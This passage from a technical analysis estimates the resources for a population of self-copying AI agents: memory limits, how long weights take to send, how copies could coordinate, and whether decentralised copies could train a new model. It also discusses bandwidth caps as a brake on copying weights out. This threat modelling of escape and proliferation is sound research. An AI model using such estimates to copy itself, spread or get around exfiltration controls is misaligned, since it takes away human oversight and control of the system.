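Inference servers use this idle time by batching, which means computing the next step of many instances together. The server reads each block of weights once and applies it to all of them. With these figures, the arithmetic for about 156 instances takes as long as reading the weights once. Batching helps because it makes the multiplications larger, and larger multiplications do more work for each number they fetch. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, multiplying two tables of numbers, each with d rows and d columns,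 takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² memory reads and writes.

Memory also limits real systems in this way. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a task, and a second step calculates how to change the model's weights. The second step involves more arithmetic, but according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), writing the attempts takes more chip time because memory limits its speed.

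### Memory for context

Batching works only while every instance fits in memory. Each instance needs its own cache for the text in its context, and the chip has to read that cache at every step too. The cache's size varies by model. If it took 100 kilobytes per token, an invented figure, a chip with 26 GB free after loading the weights could hold about 260,000 tokens across all instances.

| Text each instance has in context | Cache per instance | Instances that fit | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
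|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 0.2 GB | 130 | 25 | 3,250 |
| 10,000 tokens | 1 GB | 26 | 25 | 650 |
| 100,000 tokens | 10 GB | 2 | 27 | 54 |

These are upper limits, because the server also needs some memory to run. A chip that could handle 130 short conversations has room for only two agents whose contexts are full of logs and files from a long task. If one of them starts a third instance with an equally long context, the server has to make one of the three wait, or discard the cache of one of them and recompute it later.

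Instances that begin with the same text need less memory, because the server can store the shared part once. If 26 agents share 9,000 tokens and each has 1,000 of its own, their caches take up 3.5 GB instead of 26 GB. An agent that splits into several instances halfway through a task would also save memory this way, though the proportion saved would shrink as each instance added its own text.

Loading the weights a second time on the same chip usually makes things worse. Two copies of Qwen3.6-27B at 2 bytes per parameter need 108 GB, which is more than an 80 GB chip can hold. At 1 byte per parameter they fit, but they leave only 26 GB for caches, compared with 53 GB for a single copy. The chip also has to read 54 GB of weights to generate one token for every instance, instead of the 27 GB it would read if all the instances shared one copy. A second copy helps if the machine has another chip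 that is idle. On the same chip, it gives some protection if the server program crashes, but none if the chip fails.

Some models read fewer of their weights from memory for each token. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only some parts of the model. It uses about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters for each token, so one instance reads perhaps 10 GB at each step. But the whole model still has to be in memory, and Air and colleagues used two H100 chips for its 119 GB of weights. Tokens from different instances also go through different parts, so a server running many instances still reads most of the weights.

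An agent that uses a company's API can add instances without filling its own machine, because the company spreads requests over many chips. The agent's limits are the price and the number of requests the company allows.

### Sending the weights

A copy on another machine doesn't compete for the first machine's memory, but the weights have to get there. Network speeds are in bits per second, and a byte is 8 bits:

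transfer time in seconds = size in GB × 8 ÷ speed in gigabits per second

| Files | Typical home upload (60 megabits a second) | 1 gigabit a second | 100 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, compressed (22 GB) | 49 minutes | 3 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Qwen3.6-27B (54 GB) | 2 hours | 7 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (119 GB) | 4.4 hours | 16 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 1 terabyte (1,000 GB) | 37 hours | 2.2 hours | 80 seconds |
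| Kimi K3 (1,560 GB) | 58 hours | 3.5 hours | 2 minutes |

Real transfers take longer if the disks are slow or other traffic uses the link, but moving the file may still be a small part of the total time. The continuous chain in Palisade's experiment took about 54 minutes per hop, while a 54 GB transfer at 1 gigabit a second would take only about 7 minutes.

Transfers that share a link slow each other down. If one machine sends the 54 GB file to ten others at once over a 1-gigabit link, each transfer gets a tenth of the link and takes 72 minutes. If it sends the file to one machine at a time, the last transfer still finishes after 72 minutes, but the first finishes after 7, so most of the new copies can start work sooner. Copying is faster still if every machine that has the file passes it on over its own link. The number of machines with the file then doubles every 7 minutes, and ten new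 copies are ready within half an hour. Copies that download the weights from a public site don't use the first machine's link.

At 7 minutes per transfer, one machine could send out 200 copies a day, and it could send even Kimi K3 almost seven times a day. A copy that has to save for two days to rent another chip, as in the earlier example, spreads far more slowly. So for most copies, finding and paying for chips would limit spread more than moving the weights would.

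A developer can slow the copying of its model's weights by restricting bandwidth further. If it capped all outgoing traffic from the machines that store the weights at 10 megabits a second, a 1,560 GB file would take two weeks to transfer. The same link could still carry the text of about 8,000 instances writing 37 tokens a second, because at roughly 4 bytes per token each instance sends about 150 bytes a second. The cap would have to cover every route out of the building, and it would not limit the copying of weights that are already public.

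### Copies that work together at a distance

Text takes so little bandwidth that distant copies can exchange messages almost freely, but reading them all is harder. If each of 1,000 agents sends all the others a 1,000-token report, every agent receives about a million tokens, nearly four times the maximum that Qwen3.6-27B accepts. The agents would have to skip or summarize most of the reports. This is one reason the coordination overhead in Gunther's law would remain even with unlimited bandwidth.

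Signals also take time to arrive. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the delay for a message and its reply at tens to hundreds of milliseconds over the internet, compared with less than ten millionths of a second inside a data centre. The internet delay would barely slow agents that exchange text, because writing a 500-token message at 37 tokens a second already takes over 13 seconds.

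The delay matters a great deal if several machines run one instance together. Large models often spread each layer over several chips, which then have to combine their results after every one or two multiplications. In an example from Epoch AI, a model has 120 layers with two multiplications each, so one token could require 240 exchanges. The delays add up to about 2 milliseconds per token if each exchange takes 9 millionths of a second, and to 12 seconds if each takes 50 milliseconds.

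The machines could instead hold different layers and pass each token along a chain. If each token needed four hand-offs of 50 milliseconds each, an instance could write at most 5 tokens a second. Many instances could use the chain at once, so total output might be fairly high, but each instance would be slow. To work fast, copies on different continents have to run as separate agents, each with its own context and only the information the others have sent it.

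### Why training needs more bandwidth

A copy needs to receive the weights only once, but training keeps changing them, so machines that train a model together have to keep their versions in sync. In data parallelism, the simplest method, every machine has the whole model and processes different text. Each machine calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how each weight should change. The machines then average their gradients, update their weights and start the next step.

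A gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so every training step moves at least as much data as copying the model. Epoch AI calculated that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, over home connections of 60 megabits a second would take about 5,000 years, with about 235,000 updates of about 8 days each. Sending the finished weights once, at 1 byte per parameter, would take about a day. With the same training method and connections, a gradient exchange could finish within ten minutes only for models of up to about 600 million parameters.

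The machines also have to wait for one another, so if one is slow or breaks down, the rest stand idle. Faults are frequent in large clusters. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Independent copies don't have this problem, because a copy that fails stops only its own work.

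### Limits inside data centres

Data centres have links thousands of times as fast as a home connection, but moving data still limits how large a training run can be. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates this limit for runs that must finish within three months. It finds that moving data would begin to waste a lot of the chips' time above about 10²⁸ operations, and that no number of chips could complete a run above about 10³¹ in that time. Epoch AI's summary of the work gives figures twice as high.

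The upper limit comes from delays that follow one another. A common rule for efficient training uses 20 tokens of text per parameter. A model with N parameters then needs 20N tokens, and if each step covers B tokens, training takes 20N/B steps. In every step, the calculation passes through n layers forwards and then backwards, with four exchanges between chips for each layer. If an exchange takes at least time t, then

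shortest possible training time = (20N/B) × 4nt

With 4 million tokens per step, 120 layers and 9 millionths of a second per exchange, the largest model that could be trained in three months has about 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ operations. Adding chips can't shorten the time spent on these exchanges, which is like the serial part of a job in Amdahl's law. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, as it might between continents, the same formula would give a limit of about 70 billion parameters. Training over the internet therefore has to avoid splitting layers between distant machines.

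Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected better connections between chips to raise the limit on training by no more than a factor of 100. Delays had improved more slowly than any other important hardware measure since 2017. They saw more promise in larger batches, meaning more text per training step, and in models with fewer but wider layers. Larger batches eventually stop helping, and nobody had published reliable evidence on when this happens for the largest models. Under a more optimistic assumption about batches, training would start to lose efficiency at about 3 × 10³⁰ operations instead of 2 × 10²⁸.

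In 2024 the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and Epoch AI expected runs to reach the first threshold, about 400 times higher, in about three years. At its assumed growth rate of four to five times a year, that would take closer to four years. By the end of 2025 it estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations, about a seventh of that threshold. These limits apply to training one model quickly and don't cap how many copies of the finished model can run.

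### Training over the internet

Researchers have found ways to train with much less communication. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each group of machines trains its own version of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, the groups need 500 times less bandwidth, and the model performs only slightly worse. Developers can also round the numbers they send, send the smallest changes later, or continue training while the data is being sent.

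These savings make computing less efficient, and the loss grows with the number of groups. Going from one group to eight has about the same effect as cutting the computing power by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI notes that if that pattern continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre for the same result.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published run, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens and let participants join and leave freely. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, compressed their changes to the model more than 146-fold, and took about 70 seconds to exchange them. The chips were therefore computing about 94.5 percent of the time.

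Lidin and colleagues assume that each node downloads at no more than 500 megabits a second. Their compression settings imply updates of about 2 GB, so a participant would have to download about 37 GB from 19 others. If a node is one participant, that would take ten minutes, far longer than the reported 70 seconds. If the cap applied to each of a participant's eight chips, the download would take about 75 seconds, but the participant would need about 4 gigabits a second, far more than most homes have. The chips, NVIDIA B200s, were not home equipment either.

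Avraham and colleagues built Agora, a system that comes closer to training on home computers. They used it to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. The 330 contributing machines were mostly consumer hardware, and machines left 607 times during the run. Each machine held only one of the model's seven sections, and the system compressed the data passing between sections about a hundredfold. Per unit of computing power, the network processed 63 percent as many tokens as H100 chips in a data centre. Since no contributor had all the weights, an agent that captured one of these machines could not have copied the whole model from it.

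In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across its own sites in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. This was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training would have been over such links. A central program combines changes from whichever groups of chips are ready, so one failed group doesn't stop the others. In simulations with 1.2 million chips and frequent failures, eight groups did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that can drop failed machines. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) found no meaningful loss of quality in models of up to 9 billion parameters.

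| Run | Parameters | Machines | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups of eight H100s | Computing 82.1% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 groups of at least eight B200s at once | Computing about 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 machines, mostly consumer hardware | 63% of a data centre's tokens per unit of computing power |
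| Google DeepMind (2026) | 12 billion | Data centres in four US regions | Over 20 times as fast as conventional training |

The percentages measure different things, so the table is not a ranking. A group can spend 94.5 percent of its time computing and still learn less from each calculation because it exchanges its changes rarely and in compressed form. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored lower on several other tests. These results are evidence that the method works at that size, but not that it can produce a leading model, because Llama 2 dates from 2023.

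The larger gap is in scale. Covenant-72B took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations to train, which is in the range that Epoch AI estimated to be about a thousandth of the largest runs of late 2025. Training over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, four times as fast as training at the frontier, but Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to catch up this decade. Epoch AI is fairly confident that engineers can solve the bandwidth problem but doubts that such projects can gather enough chips. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) adds that firewalls and incompatible software, as well as slow links, get in the way when institutions pool their machines.

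Large companies could use the same methods with far more hardware. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that link their own data centres from communities that train over the internet. For the first group, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible training run using 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects companies to build larger single sites first.

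### What a population of copies could do

The 8,000 copies in the earlier growth example could spread and work for separate customers over ordinary connections. Training a new model together would be much harder because it would require more bandwidth.

Suppose each copy has one H100 and uses it at 30 percent of its peak speed, the share Epoch AI assumes for data centres. Together they would perform about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly the peak of Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project. In 100 days they could do 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. But with the sixfold penalty for 10,000 groups, the resulting model might be no better than one a data centre could train with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meanwhile the copies would earn nothing and owe about $38 million in rent. Training a model also takes several times as much memory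 as running it, so they would have to split even a 27-billion-parameter model between machines, as Agora does.

The copies could learn from shared experience with less network traffic. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used reinforcement learning to improve a 32-billion-parameter model, with more than 800 machines generating attempts at problems. These machines sent back their attempts rather than gradients, and they could use weights that were a few updates old, so they didn't have to wait for every change. Together they did about four times as much computing as the machines that updated the weights. A population of copies could divide the work in the same way, but it would need a few machines powerful enough to do the updates. It would also have to send the new weights to every copy, which takes about 9 minutes for 64 GB at 1 gigabit a second.

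An improvement to the harness or the prompt would need no training. The updated files are small enough to reach every copy within seconds, even over a home connection.
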